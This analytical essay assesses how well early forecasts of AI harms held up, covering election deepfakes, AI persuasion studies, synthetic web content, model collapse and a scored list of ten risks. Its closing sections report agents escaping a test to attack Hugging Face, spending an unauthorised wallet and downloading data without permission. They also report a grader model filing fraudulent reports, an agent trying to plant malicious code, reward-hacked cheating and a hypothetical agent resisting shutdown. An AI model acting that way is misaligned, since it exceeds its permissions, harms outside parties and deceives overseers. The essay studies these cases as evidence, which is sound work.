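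Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of producing the same content without AI in the 39 deceptive cases, by hiring an actor or someone good at Photoshop. The cost never exceeded a few hundred dollars. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many fakes made without AI as AI-generated ones, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to the marginal-risk question is persuasive for any single fake but less so for a thousand. An actor who charges $300 for one recording charges a lot more for a different recording in each of fifty constituencies, while the software costs almost nothing each time. The database also includes only fakes that a journalist noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that it may have gaps, though a German Marshall Fund list begun earlier had only 133 entries.

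The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. The European and French elections had 11 between them, according to the security website Europarabct. The institute found no meaningful effect on any of the results. It found many more cases in the American presidential race but called the volume "still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, likewise reported that deceptive uses in 2024 were limited compared with what people had expected.

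Slovakia's September 2023 election is the strongest candidate for one that a deepfake changed. Two days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss how to rig it. Slovak law forbids campaigning in the last 48 hours, which made it hard to reply. Chesney and Citron had described almost exactly this scenario. Šimečka lost by five percentage points, so to change the result, the recording would have had to move about one voter in forty directly from him to the winner. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that Slovak voters' existing distrust of institutions explained the result better than the recording did. Nobody measured how many people heard the recording and changed their vote.

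This last difficulty also affects all the reassuring findings. A fake that moved half a per cent of voters could decide a close race, and an ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about three points, would not detect it. According to Carter, Sam Stockwell of the Turing Institute said people should be reassured by the "lack of evidence" that AI had changed a result but could not be complacent. In Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024), David Evan Harris of Berkeley doubted that anyone would ever have the full account unless governments made the platforms cooperate. He recalled that it took about two years to piece together what had happened in 2016.

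Farid told Michigan Public (2024) that he thought AI fakes had affected people's thinking but had not changed the outcome of the American election. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue who keeps a database of political deepfakes, gave a similar account in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, saying he thought the fakes had stirred up partisan hostility and helped entrench false impressions of candidates. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on a measured effect. The two most damaging false stories of the last weeks of the campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread with little use of AI.

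Fakes can also do damage outside politics. In 2023, a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly drove down share prices.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) adds that the project thought its count was almost certainly low. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final figure as $187 million and attributes 90 per cent of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups. The final figure is more than 3,000 times the 2024 spending, but the increase is that large only because campaigns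 spent so little in 2024.

The money also paid for different kinds of advertisements. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". A viewer may take the first as a rude cartoon and the second as a recording. In Texas, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee made a deepfake of the Democrat James Talarico reading aloud his old social media posts. He had written the words but never spoken them on camera. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the AI label was tiny and in a bottom corner.

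Chesney and Citron's main precedent was a Russian operation, but most of this material came from domestic campaigns. They bought airtime under their own names, which makes the material easier to trace but harder to ban.

Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. The headline is probably right that the advertisements did not save the Republicans, who lost up and down the ballot. But Talarico's win does not show that the advertisements had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. Measuring their effect would require showing them to some voters and not to others, then comparing the two groups.

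In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some were published, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The operation therefore fooled some editors, but publication alone doesn't establish how many readers saw or believed the stories.

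Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently argued against conspiracy theories about elections, which is better than a pessimist would have predicted. Most could not recognise synthetic images, audio or video, including material they had made themselves. They would also generate such material. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a description of realistic photographs that several chatbots produced for election researchers, including one of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. These are still demonstrations of capability, and the first ones came eight years earlier.

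Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident. Bender and Shah warned in 2022 about replacing search results with a model's answers. Kevin Greene of Princeton has since tested what chatbots and Google's AI summaries tell people about how, when and where to vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that most answered 92 to 95 per cent of his questions correctly, and did worse when he asked in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 per cent is high for questions such as when the polls close. Only 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the election. But in another survey, cited by Xinhua, about 40 per cent of voters had received election details from an AI search summary, perhaps often without looking for one. Nobody seems to have counted the voters who missed the election because of a wrong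 answer.

### Can a machine change someone's mind?

Experiments can measure persuasion separately from everything else that happens in an election. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3, the model that McGuffie and Newhouse had prompted for extremist text in 2020. They had it write its own versions of real propaganda articles from foreign campaigns, then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Agreement with the articles' claims was 24.4 per cent among people who had read nothing, 47.4 per cent among those who had read the original propaganda, and 43.5 per cent among those who had read GPT-3's version.

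By 2020, a model could write propaganda nearly as persuasive as a government's. The experiment supports the DeepMind team's claim that models would make disinformation cheaper, but is slight evidence against their claim that it would be more effective. It also provides evidence that Bender and colleagues lacked, that synthetic text can persuade readers, though agreeing with an article about foreign policy is very different from joining an extremist group.

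Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasive effect of conversations with AI on a larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants talked to a model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with a control group's and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

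The most persuasive model, which the researchers had trained and prompted for the purpose, shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who disagreed at the start. These effects are very large for a conversation of about ten minutes. In the cases the researchers followed up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, so Simon and colleagues were right to doubt the fear of personalised persuasion. Packing the conversation with facts and figures worked, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30 per cent of the most persuasive model's claims were inaccurate.

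Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around 10 points.

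The researchers paid these participants, who had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to find its own listeners. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in a hundred to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot wins over four in every hundred of those. The campaign gains 400 votes per million voters, which is too few to decide most elections. But in Florida in 2000, where nearly six million people voted, the gain would have been about 2,400 votes, and George W. Bush won the state by 537.

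Simon and colleagues' point about the cost of reaching people therefore still holds for a campaign, but not for a company whose chatbot people already consult. A developer that slanted its own model would not have to pay to reach people, and training was one of the factors that most increased persuasion. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this to win an election.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, dated its adoption of AI to September 2023 because its operators had left some of their instructions to the model in published articles. Before then, the site mostly copied other outlets' stories. Afterwards, it used OpenAI's models to rewrite them with a slant. Its daily output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects.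 The researchers showed articles from before and after the change to 880 Americans, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

The study measured an effect on propaganda production, and it confirms the forecast that models would make propaganda cheaper to produce. There was no comparison site that hadn't adopted AI, so the site could have grown for other reasons. The survey participants also read what the researchers gave them. The study does not show that doubling the number of articles doubled the number of people misled, and if Simon and colleagues are right about demand, it probably didn't.

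### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron's most original forecast has proved fairly accurate. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno reported five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something embarrassing. Some then saw the politician claim that the story was misinformation, while others saw an apology or no response. The false denial won the politician more support than an apology or silence when the report was in writing, but it mostly failed when participants watched a video of the politician making the remark.

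The failure counts against the forecast, which was about recordings. But the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing fake video. People who have since watched hundreds of them may be more willing to believe a denial. In Ternovski and colleagues' experiments, the warnings made people doubt genuine clips, which suggests how this could happen.

Politicians have dismissed real recordings and photographs as fakes. The Atlantic mentions a Republican candidate who promoted the theory that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. In 2024 some Republicans used an unreliable detector to claim that a real telephone call from President Biden to Harris was synthetic, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*. That August, Trump said that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. These reported cases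 include no evidence that the excuse kept a politician in office.

Simon and colleagues objected that the excuse doesn't depend on the technology. Their example is Trump's suggestion that the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, was not authentic. The *New York Times* reported this on 28 November 2017, two weeks before the first widely read article on deepfakes. This example is a better precursor to the liar's dividend than the cries of "fake news" that Chesney and Citron cited. It also makes AI's contribution to the liar's dividend uncertain.

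### How much of the web is synthetic?

Several groups have tried to measure content pollution by running AI-text detectors on large samples of web pages. Their results differ widely because they used different samples and defined AI writing differently.

| Source | Sample | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) | 65,000 English-language articles published from 2020 to May 2025 | More than half of the text | About half of new articles by late 2024, then level |
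| Ahrefs, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025) | 900,000 pages new in April 2025 | Any of the text | 74 per cent (2.5 per cent entirely AI) |
| Russell and colleagues, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) | 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers, summer 2025 | Part or all of the text | About 9 per cent |

Graphite and Ahrefs both work in search-engine marketing, and their samples include a lot of text that companies write to attract clicks. Graphite drew its articles from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many newspapers block. The marketing text and the missing newspapers both raise the measured AI share. The newspaper figure is probably a better guide to what people looking for news will find.

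Detectors make two kinds of error. They flag some human writing as AI, and they miss some AI writing. If a detector wrongly flags a share *a* of human pages and misses a share *b* of AI pages, and the true AI share is *p*, it will report a share

*q* = *p*(1−*b*) + (1−*p*)*a*

and so the true share is

*p* = (*q*−*a*)/(1−*a*−*b*)

Graphite estimated that its detector wrongly flags 4.2 per cent of human-written articles, by testing articles from before ChatGPT, and misses 0.6 per cent of AI articles, by testing articles it had generated with GPT-4o. At those rates, a reported AI share of 50 per cent means a true share of 48 per cent. But people use many models and edit the output, so the detector may miss more AI articles in practice. If it misses a fifth of them, the true share is 60 per cent.

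False alarms distort an estimate more when the true share of AI text is low. With Graphite's error rates, a reported 9 per cent would mean a true 5 per cent. Russell and colleagues used a different detector, which makes fewer false alarms. Detectors also misjudge some writers more often than others. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the essays as AI. Newer detectors are better, but a measurement of the whole web includes many non-native writers.

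Bender and Hanna's prediction that reliable sources would become harder to find concerns what readers encounter, rather than how many pages are synthetic. Graphite found that 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results were still human-written, so search engines seem to have kept much of the synthetic half away from readers. That could change, and local news may be worse off. In November 2026 the Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn reported on several local news sites that it suspected were run by AI. According to Deck's summary, at least three journalists' pages on one of the sites carried stories they had not written and photographs of other people.

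Some pollution is deliberate. The Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, lists attempts to poison the data that chatbots rely on among the threats it saw in the 2025 elections. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published millions of articles in 2024 and had few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false stories 33 per cent of the time. *Grooming chatbots or data voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues, reports a repeat of the test that year with different questions, which found a rate of 5 per cent. Chatbots cited the network mainly when reliable sources had written nothing on the subject. NewsGuard had asked about stories it already knew the network was spreading, and chatbots are most likely to go wrong on those.

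### The 90 per cent estimate

People often quote a much bolder forecast, that 90 per cent of online content will be synthetic by 2026. It became famous through *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which attributed the figure of "as much as 90 per cent" to unnamed experts. Europol took it from *Deepfakes* (2020), by the political consultant Nina Schick. Her forecast appears to have concerned online video, but by the time Europol repeated it, it covered all online content. In January 2023, Schick told Yahoo Finance that AI might generate 90 per cent of online content by 2025.

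This forecast has failed, or will have by the end of the month, but the harms critics did not originate it, so its failure should not count against them. About half of new articles are AI-generated, which is well short of 90 per cent, and most of what is online was written before ChatGPT existed. Ahrefs' figure of 74 per cent comes closest, but it includes any page on which a model touched up a paragraph. In a small test of video in 2025, Kapwing, a company that makes editing software, opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21 per cent, were AI-generated.

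The estimate of "as much as 90 per cent" gave only an upper limit, so a figure of 3 per cent would be consistent with it. That may be why the estimate lasted so long. It is also a good example of what Hagendorff called a citation chain, since hundreds of articles repeated the number and probably very few of their writers checked its source.

### Model collapse

The 2021 paper on stochastic parrots had remarked that synthetic text would end up in later training data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed what can happen then. The process goes like this:

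1. Developers train a model on human writing, which contains many common expressions and a great many rare ones.
2. The model writes a large but finite amount of text. By chance, some of the rare expressions don't occur in it.
3. Developers train a second model on that text alone. It cannot learn an expression that isn't there, so it never uses it.
4. The second model's output loses some more, and the third model learns from that.

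A hypothetical example shows how quickly models trained on other models' output can lose rare expressions. Suppose an expression occurs once in every 1,000 human sentences, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous model. The chance that the expression is missing from the first synthetic batch is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent. Once it is missing from a batch, later models cannot learn it. Models also make small mistakes, which the next generation learns as if they were facts about language.

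Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation of the model on the previous one's output. They gave each generation a passage about medieval church architecture to continue. The ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In the laboratory, the models got only slightly worse when the researchers kept a random tenth of the original human text in every generation's training data. In the invented example, including 100 human sentences in each new batch would give a lost expression about a 10 per cent chance of returning in that batch.

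Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out why this helps. They compared two policies. A developer can replace the old data with each new batch of synthetic text, or add the new batch to everything already collected. In a simple statistical model, replacement adds the same amount of error, *E*, in every generation, so after *n* generations the error is *nE* and it grows for ever. If the data accumulates, the *n*th batch is only one part in *n* of the total and adds only *E*/*n*². The sum

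*E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...)

never exceeds about 1.64*E*, however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models and image generators gave the same pattern.

Accumulation is much closer to what happens on the web, where new pages are added without deleting the old ones. Developers also filter the data they collect, and they now deliberately train models on synthetic text that they have checked. Language models kept improving while the synthetic share of new articles rose from almost nothing to about half. A developer who ignored the problem could still waste money collecting more data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that even a small share of bad synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set.

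Bender and colleagues had also worried that stereotypes would build up from one generation of models to the next. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot found some support for this in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024). When they trained image models repeatedly on earlier models' output, minority groups gradually disappeared from the data and the models became less fair to them. This was a laboratory experiment, and it did not include all the ways a chatbot's developers can train against stereotypes. It is still unknown whether training on earlier models' output has made today's chatbots more prejudiced.

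## Whether this record bears on forecasts of catastrophe

The early forecasters were right about sexual deepfakes and, so far, mostly wrong about elections. People now cite records like theirs as a reason to believe or dismiss warnings of extinction. To do that fairly, they need a sample of forecasts chosen without hindsight.

### The forecasts that people remember

In June 2026, an article by Darren O'Connor about the stochastic parrots paper reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers. O'Connor's message was that every warning in the paper had come true, according to Latent Space's *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* (2026). A reader there listed the five warnings: larger models would be fluent without understanding language, amplify bias, damage the environment, be trained on data nobody could audit, and concentrate cultural power in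 a few rich companies.

Counting all five warnings as successful forecasts is too generous. The warnings about training data and the environment largely described existing conditions, since developers were already using datasets too big to audit and researchers had already estimated the emissions. The warning about understanding isn't a forecast of harm, and one reader objected that it had aged very poorly now that models prove theorems. The list omits the forecast about extremist recruitment, and there is still no good evidence that a language model has recruited anybody. In 2023, Gebru's own institute, DAIR, claimed only that "many" of the harms had occurred.

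Luck can produce an impressive record if enough people make predictions. Suppose 200 people each make five predictions about a new technology, and each prediction has a one in five chance of coming true. On average, one or two of them will get at least four right by chance. Journalists will write about those one or two, and few people will look up the other forecasters' predictions.

People who forecast catastrophe benefit from the same bias. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had attacked another company, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) described a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of existential risk. Fortune (2026) noted that many people had dismissed predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. Sceptics, in turn, like to recall OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

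### Ten anticipated risks, four years later

A fairer method is to check every entry on a list written in advance. The ten risks that Weidinger and colleagues labelled "anticipated" in 2022 are a reasonable choice because they include dull forecasts as well as striking ones.

Fraud is one of the clearest correct forecasts, although the team cited no evidence for it at the time. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its chatbot, Claude, to invent professional identities, pass technical tests and keep remote jobs at large American companies. In an experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) found that about 54 per cent clicked a link in scam emails that an AI system had researched and written. The share was the same for emails by human experts and 12 per cent for ordinary spam. The experiment measured clicks rather than money lost, and nobody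 has a good estimate of how much models add to total fraud. Weidinger and colleagues also put cheating in exams under this heading. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, 18 per cent of undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work.

The same Anthropic report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Weidinger and colleagues had also mentioned malware that changes its own features to avoid detection. In November 2025 Google described an early, experimental version that used a language model to rewrite its own code but could not yet break into anything.

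The evidence on surveillance is weaker. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned users, probably in China, who had used ChatGPT to debug and advertise a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests. OpenAI did not identify anyone the tool had harmed.

Weidinger and colleagues expected people to rely too much on chatbots that seem human, but they said little about how attached users might become. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. That October the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Attachment isn't always harmful, but Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier users of a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on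 it. That may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

Three of the risks concern what chatbots can get from their users or find out about them:

- **Manipulation.** Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used guilt, neediness or a similar tactic. In experiments these replies kept people talking up to 14 times as long.
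- **Extracting private information.** Xiao Zhan and colleagues (2025) had 502 people talk to chatbots, some of which they had instructed to draw out personal details. Those chatbots obtained significantly more information, especially when they seemed sympathetic.
- **Guessing private facts.** Robin Staab and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the posts of 520 Reddit users. The model's first guess about traits such as sex, income and location was right about 85 per cent of the time.

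The forecast about jobs has been the least accurate. Weidinger and colleagues feared that customer-service work would become faster and more monotonous. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer had introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, the less experienced ones improved most, and customers treated them more politely. The evidence on employment is mixed. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues reported a 13 per cent relative fall in the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), using Danish records, found that AI had practically no effect on earnings or hours. Weidinger and colleagues also wrote that widespread unemployment was unlikely in the short to medium term, and this has been correct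 so far.

The forecast has been more accurate for creative work. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for freelance writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to advertisements for work that is harder to automate. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied literary writing, which is closer than advertising copy to the work of Neil Gaiman, whose style the 2022 paper mentioned. They trained models on the complete works of individual authors, and expert readers preferred the models' imitations to those by trained human writers. In a University of Cambridge survey the same year, 39 per cent of 258 British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income.

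The last forecast, that access to AI would be unequal, was the safest. Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used AI in late 2025, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones.

| Anticipated risk | Best evidence | Grade | Does it fit the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about private facts | Test on 520 Reddit users | Capability demonstration | Yes, but no known victim |
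| Help with malicious code | Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Reported case | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | Operatives in remote jobs | Reported case | Yes |
| Surveillance and censorship | Tool for monitoring protest posts | Short of a reported case | Probably |
| Excessive reliance on humanlike chatbots | Lawsuit over a suicide | Reported case | Yes, if the allegation is true |
| Extracting private information | Experiment with 502 people | Capability demonstration | Yes, but no known victim |
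| Nudging and manipulation | Study of companion apps' farewells | Measured effect | Yes, though the harm is small |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Payroll records and a customer-support study | Measured effect | Mixed |
| Damage to creative economies | Fall in freelance advertisements | Measured effect | Yes |
| Unequal access | Microsoft's estimates of use | Measured effect | Yes |

Under the paper's definition, a risk is "observed" once there is evidence of it in language models. By that standard, the forecasts score close to ten out of ten. The score drops to six if a hit requires at least a reported case that fits the forecast, and to three if it requires measured effects that fit.

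These scores don't show how good the forecasters were, because the forecasters gave no probabilities or dates. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If nine of the ten risks came about, a forecaster who had given each a 90 per cent chance would score 0.09, while one who had given each 30 per cent would score 0.45. Weidinger and colleagues said only that the risks were "sufficiently likely to merit attention", which could mean 30 per cent or 90. Without a deadline, no entry could be proved wrong, since a harm that hasn't appeared yet still might.

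The tally shows that few items on the list were wild guesses, but that the labels were a poor guide to what came next. In 2022 disinformation was labelled "observed" and fraud "anticipated". Fraud now has many documented victims, while nobody has shown that synthetic disinformation changed an election. A government that ranked the two risks by the evidence available in 2022 would probably have put them in the wrong order.

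### From demonstration to incident

The best reason to apply this record to forecasts of catastrophe is that both kinds of forecaster see a model do something harmful in a test and infer that the same will happen outside the test, with serious results.

Forecasts that people would misuse generative AI have mostly been right. When researchers showed that a model could write propaganda, imitate a person or help with malicious code, somebody usually put it to that use within a few years. Forecasts that this misuse would have a large effect on society have been much less accurate, most clearly those about elections.

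The record should make people more confident about the early steps of a catastrophe forecast, but it provides little evidence about the last one. Suppose that in 2025 someone saw a 50 per cent chance that AI agents would soon break out of tests and attack outsiders, and a 2 per cent chance that, if they did, humans would eventually lose control for good. The chance of catastrophe by this route would then be 1 per cent. Once agents have broken out and attacked outsiders, the first probability becomes 100 per cent and the total doubles to 2 per cent. The total rises further only if the incidents also raise the second probability.

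### What the agent incidents are precursors of

Before 2026, loss of human control had no good precursor. It now has several candidates.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, with some safeguards switched off. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for information to help with the task. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited. In a statement quoted by KQED, the company said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

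OpenAI then set up a public list of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Agents had downloaded data without permission and spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given them. A model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI took months to notice some of these cases. When it published six of them in September, it said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, Hürriyet Daily News).

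On 28 July, agents in a routine test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models, and that the worst case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. In October AISI published a follow-up on why the model responsible, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had made the attempt.

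Some people think these incidents foreshadow nothing worse than more careless testing. Gebru takes this view of the Hugging Face attack, and Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected to the word "rogue" and blamed faulty reward functions (the rules used to score a model's behaviour during training) for how the models carried out a task they had been told to do.

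That explanation is probably right, but it also supports the forecasts it is meant to refute. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, gives almost the same one. Forlini reports that he suspects OpenAI's automated graders rewarded cheating they failed to notice, and that this made later models cheat more. People who forecast loss of control have mostly worried about models that pursue a badly specified goal by whatever means work, rather than models that rebel out of malice. A model that breaks into another company's servers to do better on a test is a small example of what they described. Both sides largely agree about the cause but disagree about whether the problem will get worse as models become more capable.

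Others suspect that such accounts of danger are marketing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay and colleagues that investors take OpenAI's stories about danger as evidence of power. Lawfare called OpenAI's presentation of the breach "criti-hype", Vinsel's term, but rejected the idea that the company had staged it. The British incident is harder to explain as marketing, because the institute has no model to sell.

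Some of the incidents were autonomous cyberattacks, so the incidents clearly count as precursors of such attacks. They also support a forecast by Narayanan, who thought talk of catastrophe was a distraction. He predicted in 2023 that language models connected to the internet would make mistakes that hurt people.

Whether these incidents are precursors of a permanent loss of control depends on how broadly someone defines the harm. There are now plenty of cases in which an AI system acted against its developer's wishes and attacked outsiders, but there seem to be none in which people could not stop the system, since they regained control once they noticed what was happening. The most worrying part is that OpenAI sometimes took months to notice, because a more capable agent could do a great deal in that time.

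Small asteroid impacts help people estimate the chance of a big one because the relation between size and frequency is known. Nobody has found such a relation for misbehaving AI agents, but a large collection of small incidents might eventually help people estimate the chance of a big one. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, has begun such a collection in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). It has found 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and it scores each for overreach and deception; 25 involve some of both.

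### Reasons not to carry the record over

People who forecast survivable harms can learn from their mistakes. Crootof lost her bet about deepfakes and elections within six months, and anyone who had shared her expectation could revise it. Errors in forecasts of extinction are harder to correct, because a forecaster who puts the chance far too low will never find out, and one who puts it too high can always say that the danger lies further ahead.

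*What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only direct attempt to find out whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to forecasts of long-term risk. It uses data from the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, which also included questions about the near future. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The paper compares each participant's accuracy on those 38 with the same person's estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as inaccurate ones.

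This is weak evidence, because 38 questions are few and nearly all the participants were good forecasters, which makes differences in skill hard to detect. Still, it seems relevant that everyone underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters, who were much less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Anyone who relied on the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk because they expected slow progress now has less reason to, but the result is little evidence about whether capable machines would escape human control.

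The two kinds of forecast also came mostly from different people. Bender's success in predicting some harms doesn't make Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any more reliable. If a good record makes a forecaster more credible, the critics' record would count against forecasts of catastrophe, since the critics reject them. But their successful predictions were about what people would do with language models. They were less successful in judging how capable the models would become, and their doubts about catastrophe rest partly on that judgement. In 2021, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether larger models brought anyone closer to general language understanding. Later models have done things that most people would have thought impossible for a system that strings words together without understanding them.

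The camps were never completely separate. Geoffrey Irving, one of DeepMind's 23 authors, later became chief scientist at the British institute that ran the July test.

Most of the forecasts that came true were easy to make. Criminals have used every new means of communication for fraud, so almost anyone could have guessed in 2022 that they would use language models. Suppose 98 per cent of the risks a good forecaster lists come true, and 95 per cent of those a mediocre one lists. If a reader has no idea which of them wrote a list of ten risks, and all ten come true, the reader should be only 58 per cent confident that the good forecaster wrote it. Even then, the list would be evidence of skill at predicting how people misuse a new tool. Predicting that a machine will permanently escape human control is a different task, which nobody has had a chance to practise.

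### A test that both camps could accept

If old records can't settle the argument, the two camps could start keeping better records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure how accurate forecasters are about human-level AI. It recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, and a search for early signs that predict later developments. The same approach would work for social harms.

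Each forecaster would state the mechanism, the early signs, a date with a probability, and what would count against the forecast. The two entries below, including their numbers, are invented.

| | Fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | One criminal uses a model to hold hundreds of convincing conversations at once | Training rewards undetected cheating, and more capable agents hide it better |
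| Early signs | Banks find synthetic messages in a growing share of cases; losses per victim rise | Serious incidents per million hours of agent work rise; developers take longer to notice them |
| Date and probability | 60 per cent chance that total losses are a quarter above their earlier trend by the end of 2028 | 15 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an agent keeps running for 30 days after its developer tries to shut it down |
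| Counts against it | Losses stay on trend while criminals use models more | The incident rate falls while agents become more capable |

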